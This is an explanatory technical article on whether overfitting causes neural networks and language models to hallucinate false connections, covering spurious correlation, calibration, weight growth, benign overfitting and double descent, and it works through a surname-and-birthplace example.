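# Does overfitting make neural networks invent connections? Overfitting, rigid learned patterns and hallucination

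## What do overfitting, spurious correlation and hallucination mean?

A large language model is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions or billions of adjustable numbers (its weights), that produces text by predicting what comes next. These models sometimes state falsehoods as confidently as facts. Suppose a chemist named Dimitar Velkov was born in Plovdiv, Bulgaria, but a model asked for his birthplace answers "Russia". *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2025) uses surnames ending in "kov" and Russian birthplaces as an example of the associations that lead models to give wrong answers confidently.

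The answer about Velkov is a hallucination, and the link between surname and birthplace is a spurious correlation by the usual statistical definition. Overfitting is a separate issue, and means roughly that a model learned its training data too closely. That may well not have happened in the Velkov case, though people often assume it must have.

### How a model comes to answer "Russia"

Before training, a model's weights are arbitrary and so are its predictions. Developers then run a large body of text through it. At each point the model gives a score to every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. If token i has score zᵢ, its probability is

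pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

so every token gets some probability and the total is one. The training program compares this forecast with the token that really came next and computes a loss, a number for how bad the forecast was. For language models the loss is cross-entropy: minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the real next token. A forecast of 0.9 for the right token costs about 0.1, and a forecast of 0.02 costs 3.9. The program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss, then repeats this an enormous number of times. Developers do it first on a huge general corpus (pretraining) and afterwards on a smaller, more specific set of examples (fine-tuning).

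Now suppose that 80% of the people in the corpus with surnames like Velkov's were born in Russia, and that the corpus has no other clue to their birthplaces. If the model gives Russia the probability q, its average loss on these people is −0.8 ln q − 0.2 ln(1 − q), counting "elsewhere" as a single outcome. The loss is 0.69 at q = 0.5 and 0.93 at q = 0.99, where the loss on the people born elsewhere is very large. It is lowest, at 0.50, when q = 0.8. So training pushes the model to use the surname, and to match its probability for Russia to the frequency in the data.

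*Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Brunello, 2026) explains that the finished model writes by drawing each token from the distribution over its vocabulary, usually with some randomness, because always taking the likeliest token makes text repetitive. It will draw "Russia" most of the time, but the sentence the user reads will not show the 80%.

### Training error, test error and the gap between them

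Low loss on the training text is a poor guide to how a model will do on anything else. *Generalization*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, illustrates this with two students preparing for an exam from past exam papers. One memorises every past answer, so she scores 100% if the examiners reuse questions but may be helpless if they don't. The other has a bad memory but picks up patterns, and scores 90% either way.

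The textbook defines training error as the average loss over the examples the model learned from, and generalisation error as the expected loss over new examples from the same distribution. Researchers can't calculate generalisation error exactly because they don't have the whole distribution, so they estimate it on a test set of examples kept out of training. The generalisation gap is the difference between training error and generalisation error.

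Overfitting means fitting features of the training sample that do not hold in new data, which makes error on new data higher than it need be. Textbooks often define it by the gap between training error and error on new data. Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization in Deep Learning*, for example, says a model overfits when this gap is large. A large gap usually accompanies needlessly high error on new data, but not always. A model with no training error and 10% test error has a wider gap than one with 12% training error and 13% test error, but it is the better model because its test error is lower. The same textbook acknowledges that the best predictive models in deep learning often perform far better on training data than on held-out data, and that the gap matters only to the extent that it prevents lower error.

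A model underfits when it fails to capture structure in the training data. It then usually has high error on both training and test data, with little difference between the two. For example, a model that ignored surnames and gave every stranger the same odds of being Russian would be underfitting.

Memorisation, the storing of particular training examples, is something else again, although many writers treat it as a synonym for overfitting. A simple method called one-nearest-neighbour shows why they differ. It stores the entire training set and answers each new question with the label of the most similar stored example. Its training error is always zero, which makes it a case of interpolation, the exact fitting of every training example, noise included. And yet, if the labels are free of noise, its predictions approach the best possible as the data grow, under mild conditions. (A language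 model that has stored Velkov's real birthplace has memorised something too, and is the better for it.)

### Two kinds of spurious correlation

In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, which can happen in two different ways. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024), a survey of the subject, includes both when it defines the relationship as "coincidental or confounded by an external variable". Wang and colleagues use nearly the same wording.

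Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, distinguish the two with examples about the moon. In one small sample, the phase of the moon happens to correlate with air pollution, but the correlation disappears in a new sample because it was due to chance. The height of the tides and the brightness of the night are consistently correlated because the moon drives both. Changing the tide would not brighten the sky, so this correlation is spurious in the statistician's sense, but it would still work well for predicting tides from moonlight.

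The link between the moon and pollution is a chance correlation, which exists only in the training sample and disappears in new data. The link between tides and moonlight is a non-causal regularity, which holds beyond the training sample even though neither causes the other. Surname and birthplace are also related in this second way, since both depend on where a person's family lived and neither determines the other. In a million new biographies, people with surnames ending in "-kov" would still come disproportionately from Russia.

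Suppose the training text mentions three people with the middle initial Q, all from Peru by chance, and the model learns that Q means Peru. The rule is right for all three people in training but nearly always wrong afterwards. This is overfitting, and it will show up as errors on the test set. The rule that "kov" means Russia, by contrast, is wrong for 20% of people with such names in both the training and test sets, so it adds nothing to the generalisation gap. A model that dropped it would do worse on new data. The wrong answer about Velkov could therefore come from a network that has not overfitted.

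A model that relies on a non-causal regularity can also fail across the board when the data come from a new source. Bell and Wang describe a classifier that learned to tell cows from camels largely by the background, since photographers tend to find cows in pastures and camels in deserts. It went wrong on a cow standing on sand. They also cite a pneumonia detector whose designers found it responding to a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the X-ray, at slightly different positions in different hospitals. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut. It usually gives the right answer in training, and the model uses it in place of the evidence that decides the case. A test set drawn from the same photographs or hospitals would contain the same shortcut and might not reveal the problem. The definitions of test error and the generalisation gap assume that training and test data share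 a distribution, so the concept of overfitting is much less useful when they don't.

Many researchers use the word more loosely than this. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* says that models "overfit" to surface-level correlations such as surnames, but its theoretical part argues that any model which generalises will inevitably pick them up. These statements contradict each other if "overfit" has its textbook meaning. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021), a guide for academics, warns that complex models have more capacity to "overfit spurious correlations". Its example is an old legend about a tank detector that learned the weather instead, because the photographs with tanks and those without came from different days. This counts as overfitting if the photographs are treated as a sample of all pictures of tanks, because the blue sky was then an accident of the sample, but not if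 they are treated as a sample of pictures from those particular days, in which the sky was a perfectly reliable cue.

The meaning of "spurious" varies at least as much. Bell and Wang reviewed an initial set of 65 papers and found very few that relied on a causal definition. Researchers instead called correlations spurious because they were irrelevant to the task, failed to generalise, were not ones a human would use, or could do social harm. The surname cue generalises, and a person forced to guess would probably use it too, but it counts as spurious on grounds of harm if the result is a machine that assigns people a nationality by name. "The model learned a spurious correlation" can therefore mean several things, and it describes overfitting only when the correlation arose by chance.

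### What counts as a hallucination

Brunello's survey acknowledges that the literature has no single definition of hallucination. Definitions differ mainly in whether they judge a statement against the facts or against a source text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses the facts, defining hallucinations as plausible but incorrect statements. Under an older usage, which Brunello traces to machine translation, a hallucination is a statement that isn't grounded in the source text. It is intrinsic if it contradicts the source and extrinsic if it adds something the source can't confirm. For example, if a document states that apples can be green, yellow or red, the answer "only blue" is an intrinsic hallucination and "all apples are delicious" is an extrinsic one.

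The choice of definition matters for guesses based on surnames. If the model is asked about another Velkov, who really is from Russia but about whom it also has no information, it may answer "Russia" again. That answer is true but no better supported than before, so it counts as a hallucination if the term means an ungrounded statement, but not if it means a false one. The reverse holds when a model faithfully repeats an error from a document that the user supplied, because the output is false but well grounded. A definition broad enough to cover both uses is a plausible but false or unsupported statement that a model presents as fact.

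A fabricated connection is one kind of hallucination, a claim that two items, such as a person and a birthplace, are related in a way they are not. Many hallucinations are errors of other kinds. In one of Brunello's examples, a model reads that the Eiffel Tower is 330 metres (1,083 feet) tall and reports 1,083 metres. In another, a model loses count of somebody's apples halfway through a sum. TechTarget's *Why does AI hallucinate, and can we prevent it?* even counts a reply that gives directions to a grocery store when the user wanted a cookie recipe. These errors may have different causes from fabricated connections and may need different fixes.

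### Calibration

"Confident" needs some care too. A model is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often it is right: of all the answers to which it gives 80%, 80% should be correct. Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, describe the usual yardstick, expected calibration error. One sorts the n predictions into bins by confidence, takes the difference between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the differences, weighting each bin by its size:

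ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / n) × |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

where Bₘ is the set of predictions in bin m. A bin with an average confidence of 0.92 and an accuracy of 0.75 shows a difference of 0.17.

Calibration describes many answers taken together, so it doesn't guarantee that any one of them is right. The model that gives Russia 80% for every "kov" is calibrated on that group, but it is still wrong about one person in five. If it then writes "Velkov was born in Russia" without qualification, the sentence is overconfident even though the probability behind it is calibrated. A model that gave Russia 99% on the same evidence would also be miscalibrated.

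### The claim that overfitting causes hallucination

Many lists of the causes of hallucination include overfitting. TechTarget names it as one of four causes, along with limits on training data, limits on how much text a model can take in at once, and failures of attention (the mechanism by which a model weighs the parts of its input). IBM's *What are AI hallucinations?* has an entry for "overfitting and spurious patterns". SAS's page of the same title attributes hallucination to both overfitting and underfitting, which comes close to attributing it to imperfect learning in general. The claim also appears in academic writing. *Do Large Language Models Hallucinate Electric Fata Morganas?* (2026) attributes hallucinations in overfitted models to learning spurious correlations instead of robust patterns.

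The supporting examples are weak, and several illustrate something other than overfitting. TechTarget's example is a model that has seen the phrase "roses are red" so often that it answers "red" when asked what colour roses are. But the phrase is common in English, so a fresh sample of text would contain it just as often. Cloudflare's *What are artificial intelligence (AI) hallucinations?* describes models that learned to treat the text font on certain hospitals' COVID scans as a sign of the disease. That is a shortcut, much like the metal token, and the font could well have predicted the disease in new scans from the same hospitals.

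*Hallucinations in LLMs* (Lamba, Tiwari and Gaur, 2026) lists "Overfitting and Memorization" as a single cause of hallucination. Its evidence is that GPT-2, an early language model, could reproduce long passages of its training text word for word, which shows memorisation. A copied passage is false only if the original was false or if it answers the wrong question, and the paper gives no example of copying producing a new, false connection. Brunello likewise links overfitting to duplicated text that a model repeats verbatim. He adds that later training to fit human preferences can, in the worst case, leave a model replicating text patterns without the underlying ability.

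Pesaranghader and Li make a more promising argument, though they give it only one sentence and a citation. They say that fine-tuning on small, imperfect datasets can make a model overfit to the spurious correlations in them. Small samples do contain more chance correlations, so the textbook mechanism is at least possible here.

*Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) names other causes of hallucination in its discussion of pretraining: shortcut learning, a shortage of negative examples, and teacher forcing. Teacher forcing trains a model to continue only flawless text, so an early mistake of its own can lead to errors in the rest of its output. Kalai and colleagues blame hallucination on statistical pressures in training and on tests that reward guessing.

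So when a model asserts a connection that does not exist, it may have fitted an accident of its training sample. It may also have applied a real regularity to an exception, applied a familiar pattern to a question that only looked familiar, or guessed at a fact it could not have inferred from anything it had learned. How much of the problem is due to overfitting is an empirical question, and the answer matters in practice because the remedies differ. More training data, which TechTarget recommends as a general remedy for hallucination, would soon break the link between the letter Q and Peru, but it would leave the link between "kov" and Russia about as strong as it is in the world.

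## How does fitting noise create a false connection, and why is the network confident in it?

The false rule that the middle initial Q means Peru came from three people who happened to share a birthplace. This is unlikely for any one cue, but text contains so many cues that some will match the answer by chance. Suppose a training set contains 10,000 rare cues, such as initials, unusual first names and odd phrases. Each cue belongs to three people, and 5% of everyone in the set comes from Peru. The probability that three unconnected people all come from Peru is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, so about one of the 10,000 cues should predict Peru perfectly in the training set by chance alone. With six people per cue, the expected number drops to about 0.0002.

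### The best of 10,000 irrelevant features

Suppose a researcher records one outcome for n = 50 people, along with p = 10,000 features unrelated to it. Each feature has about a 95% chance of showing a correlation with the outcome between −0.28 and 0.28 in the sample. About 500 features will fall outside that range, and a program that searches for good predictors will pick the most extreme of them.

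If the variables are independent and Gaussian (they follow the bell curve), the sample correlation r obeys an exact law, which *Efficient Test-based Variable Selection for High-dimensional Linear Models* (2017) gives as

r² ~ Beta(1/2, (n − 2)/2)

where Beta is a standard family of distributions on the numbers from 0 to 1. Let F(c) be the probability that one feature's correlation, ignoring its sign, is at most c. All 10,000 stay at or below c with probability F(c)^10,000. Setting this to one half gives the median of the largest correlation. That requires 1 − F(c) to be about ln 2 / 10,000, or 0.00007, and with n = 50 the Beta law puts c at 0.53. So the best of these irrelevant features will typically seem to account for 28% of the variation in the outcome (0.53²), and in a new sample it will account for next to nothing.

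A common rough formula, √(2 ln p / n), gives 0.61 here, which is too high for two reasons. It treats the correlation as Gaussian, although a correlation can't exceed 1, and this limit matters when n is small. It also uses √(2 ln p) = 4.29 for the largest of 10,000 Gaussian draws, when the typical value is 3.98. *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection* (Zhang, 2015) derives a more accurate formula, √(1 − p^(−2/(n−2))), which gives 0.56. When p is large, this is an approximate upper bound for any distribution of the features, provided that the outcome is Gaussian and independent of them.

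| Observations (n) | Unrelated features (p) | Median largest correlation | Rough formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100 | 0.38 | 0.43 |
| 50 | 1,000 | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| 50 | 10,000 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
| 50 | 1,000,000 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 0.39 | 0.43 |
| 200 | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 0.13 | 0.14 |

The strongest chance correlation rises slowly with extra features and falls roughly in proportion to 1/√n with extra observations. *Impacts of high dimensionality in finite samples* (2013) points out that the strongest noise feature can correlate with the outcome better than any true feature does. This can easily happen when there are few observations. In the example with 50 people, some noise feature would often correlate with the outcome more strongly than a real feature with a correlation of 0.4.

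Neural networks also combine features, which makes false connections more likely. In *Challenges of Big Data analysis*, Fan, Han and Liu (2013) simulated 60 observations of 6,400 independent variables 1,000 times. They looked for the four variables whose weighted sum best matched a fifth, unrelated variable, and found that the two could be practically indistinguishable. They note that if the fifth variable were the activity of a gene that causes a disease, a scientist with these data could not tell it from a combination of four irrelevant genes. Ordinary linear regression can even fit 50 observations exactly using 49 unrelated features and a constant.

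### Networks that learned random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how much noise real networks can fit. They took CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories, and replaced every training label with a random one, so one cat might be labeled a truck and the next a frog. A network with about 1.65 million weights still reached 100% accuracy on the training set, but it scored 9.78% on test pictures, about what guessing would achieve. When trained on the true labels, the same network also reached 100% in training and scored 85.75% on the test.

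The researchers left the training settings unchanged, and the random labels took only a small constant factor longer to learn. On the much larger ImageNet collection, a network learned 95.2% of about a million random labels drawn from 1,000 categories. Networks even fitted labels attached to images of random pixels. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a simple two-layer network with 2n + d weights can reproduce any labelling of n examples with d features each. For 50 people with 10,000 features each, that is 10,100 weights, which is tiny by present standards.

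These results count against the idea that networks generalise because training effectively confines them to simple functions. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that a network confined in that way should have had a high training error on random labels. Instead, the training error was low and only the test error was high. A network with zero training error can therefore classify new pictures with 86% accuracy or do no better than guessing.

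### How the confidence grows

Fitting noise accounts for a false answer, but a network could in principle give that answer with 55% confidence. To see why it often gives 99%, take a choice between two answers. The softmax function then reduces to

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−m))

where the margin m is the score of the favoured answer minus the score of the other.

Early in training, the network gets some examples wrong. Larger scores would increase the loss on those examples, which limits how far the scores can grow. Later, if the network is big enough, it gets every training example right, or "separates" the data. Larger scores then lower the loss on every example. A margin of 2 means 88% confidence and a loss of 0.127. Doubling the scores gives a margin of 4, 98% confidence and a loss of 0.018. Doubling them again gives 99.97% confidence and a loss of 0.0003. This added confidence comes only from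 multiplying the scores, not from new evidence. Since the loss never quite reaches zero, larger weights can always lower it further, so training keeps increasing them.

Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved this for linear models, which compute a score as a weighted sum of the features, in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*. On separable data, gradient descent, which lowers the loss in repeated small steps, makes the weights grow without limit, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of steps. The direction of the weights settles on the separator with the largest margin, the one that keeps the nearest training examples as far as possible from the boundary. The proof extends to deep networks only in special cases.

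Their theorem has a consequence for Velkov. Suppose a linear model trains on 100 people with "-kov" surnames, of whom 80 were born in Russia. If the surname is the only feature, the model can't separate the data, and the 20 exceptions keep its probability for Russia at 80%, as in the earlier calculation. If each person also has a unique middle name, the model can fit all 100 people exactly by using the middle names of the 20 exceptions to cancel the effect of their surnames.

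Let w be the surname's weight, on a scale where every training example has a margin of 1. Each person born in Russia then needs 1 − w from the middle name, and each exception needs −(1 + w). The largest-margin separator is the one with the smallest sum of squared weights,

w² + 80(1 − w)² + 20(1 + w)²

which is lowest at w = 120/202, or about 0.59. As all the weights grow, the surname's weight grows with them. By the time the training examples have a margin of 8, a new person called "-kov" with an unfamiliar middle name gets a margin of about 4.75, and a 99% probability of having been born in Russia.

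The real frequency is still 80%. The model's top answer for new people is unchanged, so its error rate is too, but its average loss on them has risen from 0.50 to more than 0.9. In this case, overfitting turned a calibrated guess into near-certainty by fitting the exceptions that had kept the model's confidence lower. It did not create the link between surname and country.

### Fewer mistakes, but costlier ones

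Something similar happened in the image classifiers of the 2010s. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) compared LeNet, a five-layer network from 1998, with ResNet, a newer design with 110 layers. LeNet's average confidence was close to its accuracy. ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was higher than its accuracy. They also found that during a long stretch of training a 110-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories, the loss on test images got worse while the error rate on the same images fell from 29% to 27%.

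Soudry and colleagues report the same pattern for a network trained on CIFAR-10. Between the 50th and the 4,000th pass through the data, its training error fell from 4% to zero and the size of its weights doubled. On held-out images, the loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18 while the error rate fell from 12.4% to 8.9%. Both can happen at once because the network makes fewer mistakes but each one adds more to the loss. In the two-answer case, a wrong answer given with 88% confidence has a loss of 2.1, and one given with 98% confidence has a loss of 4.0.

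Soudry and colleagues argue that the rising loss does not mean the model is getting worse, and that developers should use the error rate to decide how long to train. Guo and colleagues regard the rising loss as real overfitting that shows up in the probabilities instead of the answers. The two groups disagree mostly about what the model is for. The extra training helps users who need only the label, but it hurts those who must decide whether to trust it, since the model may report a false connection with 99% confidence.

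Guo and colleagues also found that calibration error grew with the depth and width of the network. It shrank with more weight decay, a penalty on large weights, and kept shrinking after the penalty had passed the level that was best for accuracy. One would expect this if growing weights cause the overconfidence, though the researchers say they can't claim causality. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (2022) reports that when networks fit their training data exactly, their calibration error approaches zero on the training set but ends up close to the error rate on test data. A network that is almost certain about everything would produce these figures, because its average confidence exceeds its accuracy by about the share of answers it gets wrong.

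As a remedy, Guo and colleagues recommend temperature scaling, which divides all of a trained network's scores by one number T, chosen on held-out data. With T = 2, a margin of 4 goes back to 2 and 98% confidence to 88%. The order of the answers stays the same, so the method lowers the network's confidence in a false answer without correcting it.

### Confidence far from the training data

Networks can also be overconfident for reasons other than overfitting. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) examines networks built from ReLUs, units that pass on positive numbers unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. Such a network divides the possible inputs into a finite number of regions, and within each region the scores are a linear function of the input. If an input is multiplied by larger and larger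 numbers, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, the scores and the gaps between them grow in proportion to the multiplier. For almost every starting point, the network's confidence in one answer approaches 100%, however little the input resembles the training data.

The proof needs only a mild condition on the weights, not noisy labels or a gap between training and test error, so a network that has not overfitted would have the same defect. Temperature scaling can't fix it either, because after the scores are divided by a constant, the network still reaches the same confidence further from the training data.

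Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem doesn't apply directly to real images, because pixels have a limited range. It doesn't apply directly to language models either, because their inputs come from a fixed vocabulary. Their experiments are better evidence of what happens in practice. A network trained on CIFAR-10 had an average confidence of 95% on its own test images and 82.5% on smoothed random noise, which belonged to none of its ten categories. A network trained on handwritten digits was less confident on noise, at 46%. When Hein and colleagues added noise images to the training and penalised the network for favouring any category on them, confidence on noise fell to 10%, an even split among the ten categories, and the error rate on ordinary images hardly changed. The network had been confident about noise partly because nothing in its training had discouraged it.

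### Calibration in newer networks

The claim that modern networks are overconfident, which writers still repeat, was about the networks of 2017. In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021) found that the newest image classifiers at the time were among the best calibrated, especially those without convolutions, the small sliding filters that earlier designs relied on. Neither size nor the amount of pretraining fully explained the difference, and they concluded that architecture was a major factor.

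Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that several newer networks, including ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT, are underconfident on ImageNet, meaning they are right more often than their probabilities imply. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an expected calibration error of 0.094. The older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but had a lower calibration error of 0.038. Temperature scaling reduced the error to 0.016 for ConvNeXt and 0.021 for the Vision Transformer.

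Hekler and colleagues note that newer networks combine massive pretraining with sophisticated regularisation, meaning techniques that restrain the fit. Some of these techniques stop training from rewarding ever larger scores. Label smoothing, for instance, might set the target for the right answer at 90% instead of 100%. With two possible answers, the loss is then lowest at a margin of 2.2 between their scores, and a larger margin raises the loss even if the network gets every training answer right. This may partly explain the underconfidence, although comparing finished networks doesn't isolate its effect.

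Underconfidence was useful on unfamiliar data. When Hekler and colleagues corrupted the images with blur, noise and other distortions, confidence rose relative to accuracy in every network. The older networks went from overconfident to extremely overconfident, while the newer ones mostly became better calibrated because they had started out underconfident. Under heavy corruption, temperature scaling worsened EVA's calibration. On medical images the ranking changed again, and convolutional networks of both generations were better calibrated than the transformers.

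Smaller, specialised networks can still be overconfident. *MUSE* (2026) presents a network that interprets millimetre-wave radio signals, which was overconfident on all four test datasets before correction. Temperature scaling cut its calibration error by 45–70%. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a mathematical analysis of two-class problems, *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* (2021), as proof that an excess of weights is not the only cause of overconfidence. It also warns that expected calibration error tends to understate the problem, because errors can cancel out when predictions are sorted into bins.

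So weight growth is a real mechanism for overconfidence, but its effect depends on the architecture, the regularisation and the data. We can't assume a network is overconfident just because it is a neural network. These results are also about classifiers, so claims about pretrained language models need separate evidence.

### How far a fitted error spreads

A network that has fitted a wrong label will not necessarily make mistakes on other examples. Zhang and colleagues replaced some or all of the labels in CIFAR-10 with random ones, and the networks fitted the training set perfectly every time, wrong labels included. Test error rose steadily with the share of random labels, but it reached 90%, the error rate of pure guessing, only as that share approached 100%. At intermediate shares, the networks still learned the real pattern from the correct labels and memorised the rest. In some circumstances,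 fitting wrong labels does almost no harm to performance on new data, which is known as benign overfitting.

With the nearest-neighbour method, an error can stay local. One wrong label among 1,000 stored examples affects only new questions whose closest match is that example, about one in a thousand on average. A neural network doesn't guarantee that errors stay local, because its training examples share weights, but it can also fit an oddity through details that few other inputs have.

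Whether noise turns into a false connection about other people thus depends on which features the network uses to fit it. If the network attributes three Peruvian birthplaces to the initial Q, it will give the wrong birthplace for nearly everyone else with that initial. If a misprint in the training text says that one particular Velkov was born in Lima, and the network ties the error to his full name, it will repeat the misprint when asked about him, but its answers about other people may be just as accurate as before.

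## Does the bias-variance trade-off still hold in large networks?

A model trained on different text would probably not repeat a misprint that puts one Velkov in Lima, but the link between "kov" and Russia would turn up in almost any large corpus. To separate these two kinds of error, statisticians imagine training the same model many times, each time on a fresh sample of data. Variance is the part of the error that comes from predictions changing with the sample, and bias is the part that remains after averaging the predictions over many samples.

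According to textbooks, larger models have lower bias and higher variance. If that were true of neural networks, the largest ones would be the most likely to learn false connections from chance patterns in their training data.

### Splitting the error into three parts

Suppose that an outcome y for an input x equals f + ε, where f is the average outcome for that input and ε is noise with mean zero and variance σ². Let h be the model's prediction for x after training on a random training set, and let h̄ be the average of h over all possible training sets. The error on a new example is then

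y − h = (y − f) + (f − h̄) + (h̄ − h)

Squaring the right-hand side gives three squares and three cross products. The cross products average to zero, because f − h̄ is a fixed number, y − f and h̄ − h each average to zero, and the noise in a new outcome is independent of the training set. What remains is

E[(y − h)²] = σ² + (f − h̄)² + E[(h − h̄)²]

or noise plus squared bias plus variance.

For example, a researcher might estimate a mean whose true value is 1 from four observations with a standard deviation of 2. The sample mean is right on average, so it has no bias. Its variance is 2²/4 = 1, so its expected squared error is 1. If she reports half the sample mean instead, her estimate averages 0.5, which makes the squared bias 0.25. Halving an estimate divides its variance by four, so the variance is also 0.25. The biased estimate therefore has an expected squared error of 0.5, half that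 of the sample mean.

More generally, multiplying the sample mean by c gives a squared bias of (1 − c)² and a variance of c². Their sum is lowest at c = 0.5, so halving is the best she can do here. Halving would be a mistake if the true mean were 3, because the squared bias would be 2.25 and the error 2.5, against 1 for the plain sample mean. Weight decay similarly pulls a network's weights towards zero, which adds some bias but reduces variance. This lowers the error only if the right weights are fairly small.

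### What the formula leaves open

The bias-variance decomposition is an algebraic identity that holds for any model and any data, as long as error is measured as squared error. (Cross-entropy has a similar formula with a different kind of average.) The derivation doesn't involve the model's size, so the claim that larger models have more variance needs separate evidence.

The bias-variance trade-off holds for some methods. A k-nearest-neighbour model predicts the average outcome of the k most similar training examples, so noise with variance σ² contributes σ²/k to the variance of the prediction. Increasing k reduces this variance but adds bias, because the average then includes less similar examples.

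In 1992, Stuart Geman and colleagues extended the claim of a bias-variance trade-off to neural networks, writing that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance". In *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018), Neal, Mittal and colleagues found that the 1992 neural network experiments did not support the claim. Geman's group had noticed the inconsistency, but blamed it on training runs that failed to converge.

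By 2018 it was well known that wider networks often had lower test error. This doesn't settle whether the trade-off holds, because test error can fall while variance rises if bias falls faster, as *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff* (2019) points out.

### Double descent

Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018), in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, measured test error in models ranging from small to very large. One of their experiments used 10,000 images of handwritten digits and a model that computes a weighted sum of N random features of each image. As N grew, test error first fell and then rose, following the textbook U shape. It peaked at N = 10,000, where the model had just enough weights to fit every image exactly and its classifications were worthless. With still more features, the error fell again, eventually below its earlier minimum.

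They named this pattern double descent. The interpolation threshold is their term for the size at which a model can just fit all its training examples. They found the same pattern in random forests, which average many decision trees, and in a small neural network trained on 4,000 images of digits. The network computes ten scores per image, so it needed about 40,000 weights, or about 50 hidden units, to fit all the examples.

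*Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) extended the finding to ResNets and to transformers, the architecture behind today's language models. It replaced the count of weights with "effective model complexity", the largest number of examples that a training procedure can fit with almost no error. Test error tends to peak when this number is close to the size of the training set. Because longer training raises effective complexity, a single large network can go through double descent as it trains, with test error falling, rising and falling again. Medium-sized networks that can barely fit their data do better when training stops early.

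More data can also do harm near the threshold. For some sizes of transformer, Nakkiran and colleagues got worse German-to-English translation from 18,000 training sentences than from 4,000, because the larger set moved the peak to models of that size. On CIFAR-10 with clean labels, test error levelled off near the threshold without peaking, but a peak appeared once they added wrong labels. On CIFAR-100, there was a peak even with clean labels. They describe their general rule as informal because they can't yet say how far from the threshold the harm extends.

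### Why the error peaks at the threshold

The earlier example of 50 people with irrelevant features shows where the peak comes from. Suppose the outcome is pure noise with variance σ², and the p features are independent, each with mean zero and variance 1. The best prediction for anyone is zero, but linear regression fits the 50 outcomes as closely as it can. If several fits are equally close, we use the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, which is the one gradient descent finds when it starts from zero.

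Averaged over many training sets, the predictions come to zero, so there is no bias and all the avoidable error is variance. It equals σ² × p/(n − p − 1) when p is below n − 1, and σ² × n/(p − n − 1) when p is above n + 1. With n = 50 this gives:

| Irrelevant features (p) | Fits the 50 outcomes exactly? | Avoidable error, as a multiple of σ² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | No | 0.26 |
| 25 | No | 1.04 |
| 40 | No | 4.4 |
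| 48 | No | 48 |
| 52 | Yes | 50 |
| 60 | Yes | 5.6 |
| 100 | Yes | 1.02 |
| 1,000 | Yes | 0.05 |
| 10,000 | Yes | 0.005 |

With a sample of 50 people, the expected error is infinite at 49, 50 or 51 features. With 50 features there is only one exact fit, and it may need huge positive and negative weights that cancel out for the people in the sample but not for anyone else. With 10,000 features there are infinitely many exact fits, and the one with the smallest overall weights gives each feature a tiny weight. For a new person, the features' contributions have random signs and mostly cancel.

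Belkin and colleagues offer the same explanation for double descent in general. In one illustration, they fitted two curves to ten points, one using 40 random features and the other using 4,000. Both curves passed through all ten points, but the one with 4,000 features was smoother, and the overall size of its weights was 159, compared with 695 for the curve with 40 features. Nakkiran and colleagues believe something similar happens in deep networks, though they say a full explanation is still missing.

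A program that searches the 10,000 features for the best single predictor would typically find a correlation of 0.53 and, by relying on it, add about 0.28σ² to the error on new people. The regression fits the noise perfectly, unlike the search, but adds only 0.005σ² because it spreads the noise over all 10,000 features.

### Benign, tempered and catastrophic overfitting

Spreading noise over 10,000 equal features also dilutes any real signal. If one of the features did predict the outcome, the smallest exact fit would keep, on average, only n/p of its true weight, which is 0.5% here, so the model would learn almost nothing even though it absorbed the noise harmlessly.

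Bartlett, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression*, worked out when a linear model can fit noise exactly and still predict almost as well as possible. They describe the data by the directions in which they vary, each direction being a weighted combination of features, with variances λ₁, λ₂ and so on from largest to smallest. For overfitting to be benign, the data must have:

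- a few directions with large variance, which the model can learn accurately from n examples
- a great many directions with small and fairly similar variances, far more of them than there are examples, in which the noise can hide
- a total variance that is small compared with n times the largest single variance.

After the first k directions, the effective number of weak ones is

Rₖ = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

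with both sums running over i > k. If the weak directions all have the same variance, Rₖ is simply how many there are. The error due to noise is then roughly σ² × (k/n + n/Rₖ), up to constants that the theorem leaves open. With 1,000 examples, ten strong directions and 100,000 equal weak ones, the bracket comes to 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02. With only 2,000 weak directions it would be 0.51, and the overfitting would no longer be harmless.

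These conditions are demanding. When the data have infinitely many directions and a fixed pattern of variances, overfitting is benign only if the variances shrink just fast enough for their sum to be finite. Bartlett and colleagues found benign overfitting under much broader conditions when the number of directions is finite but grows faster than the number of examples. "Benign" refers only to average error, so a model that overfits benignly may still make some confident mistakes.

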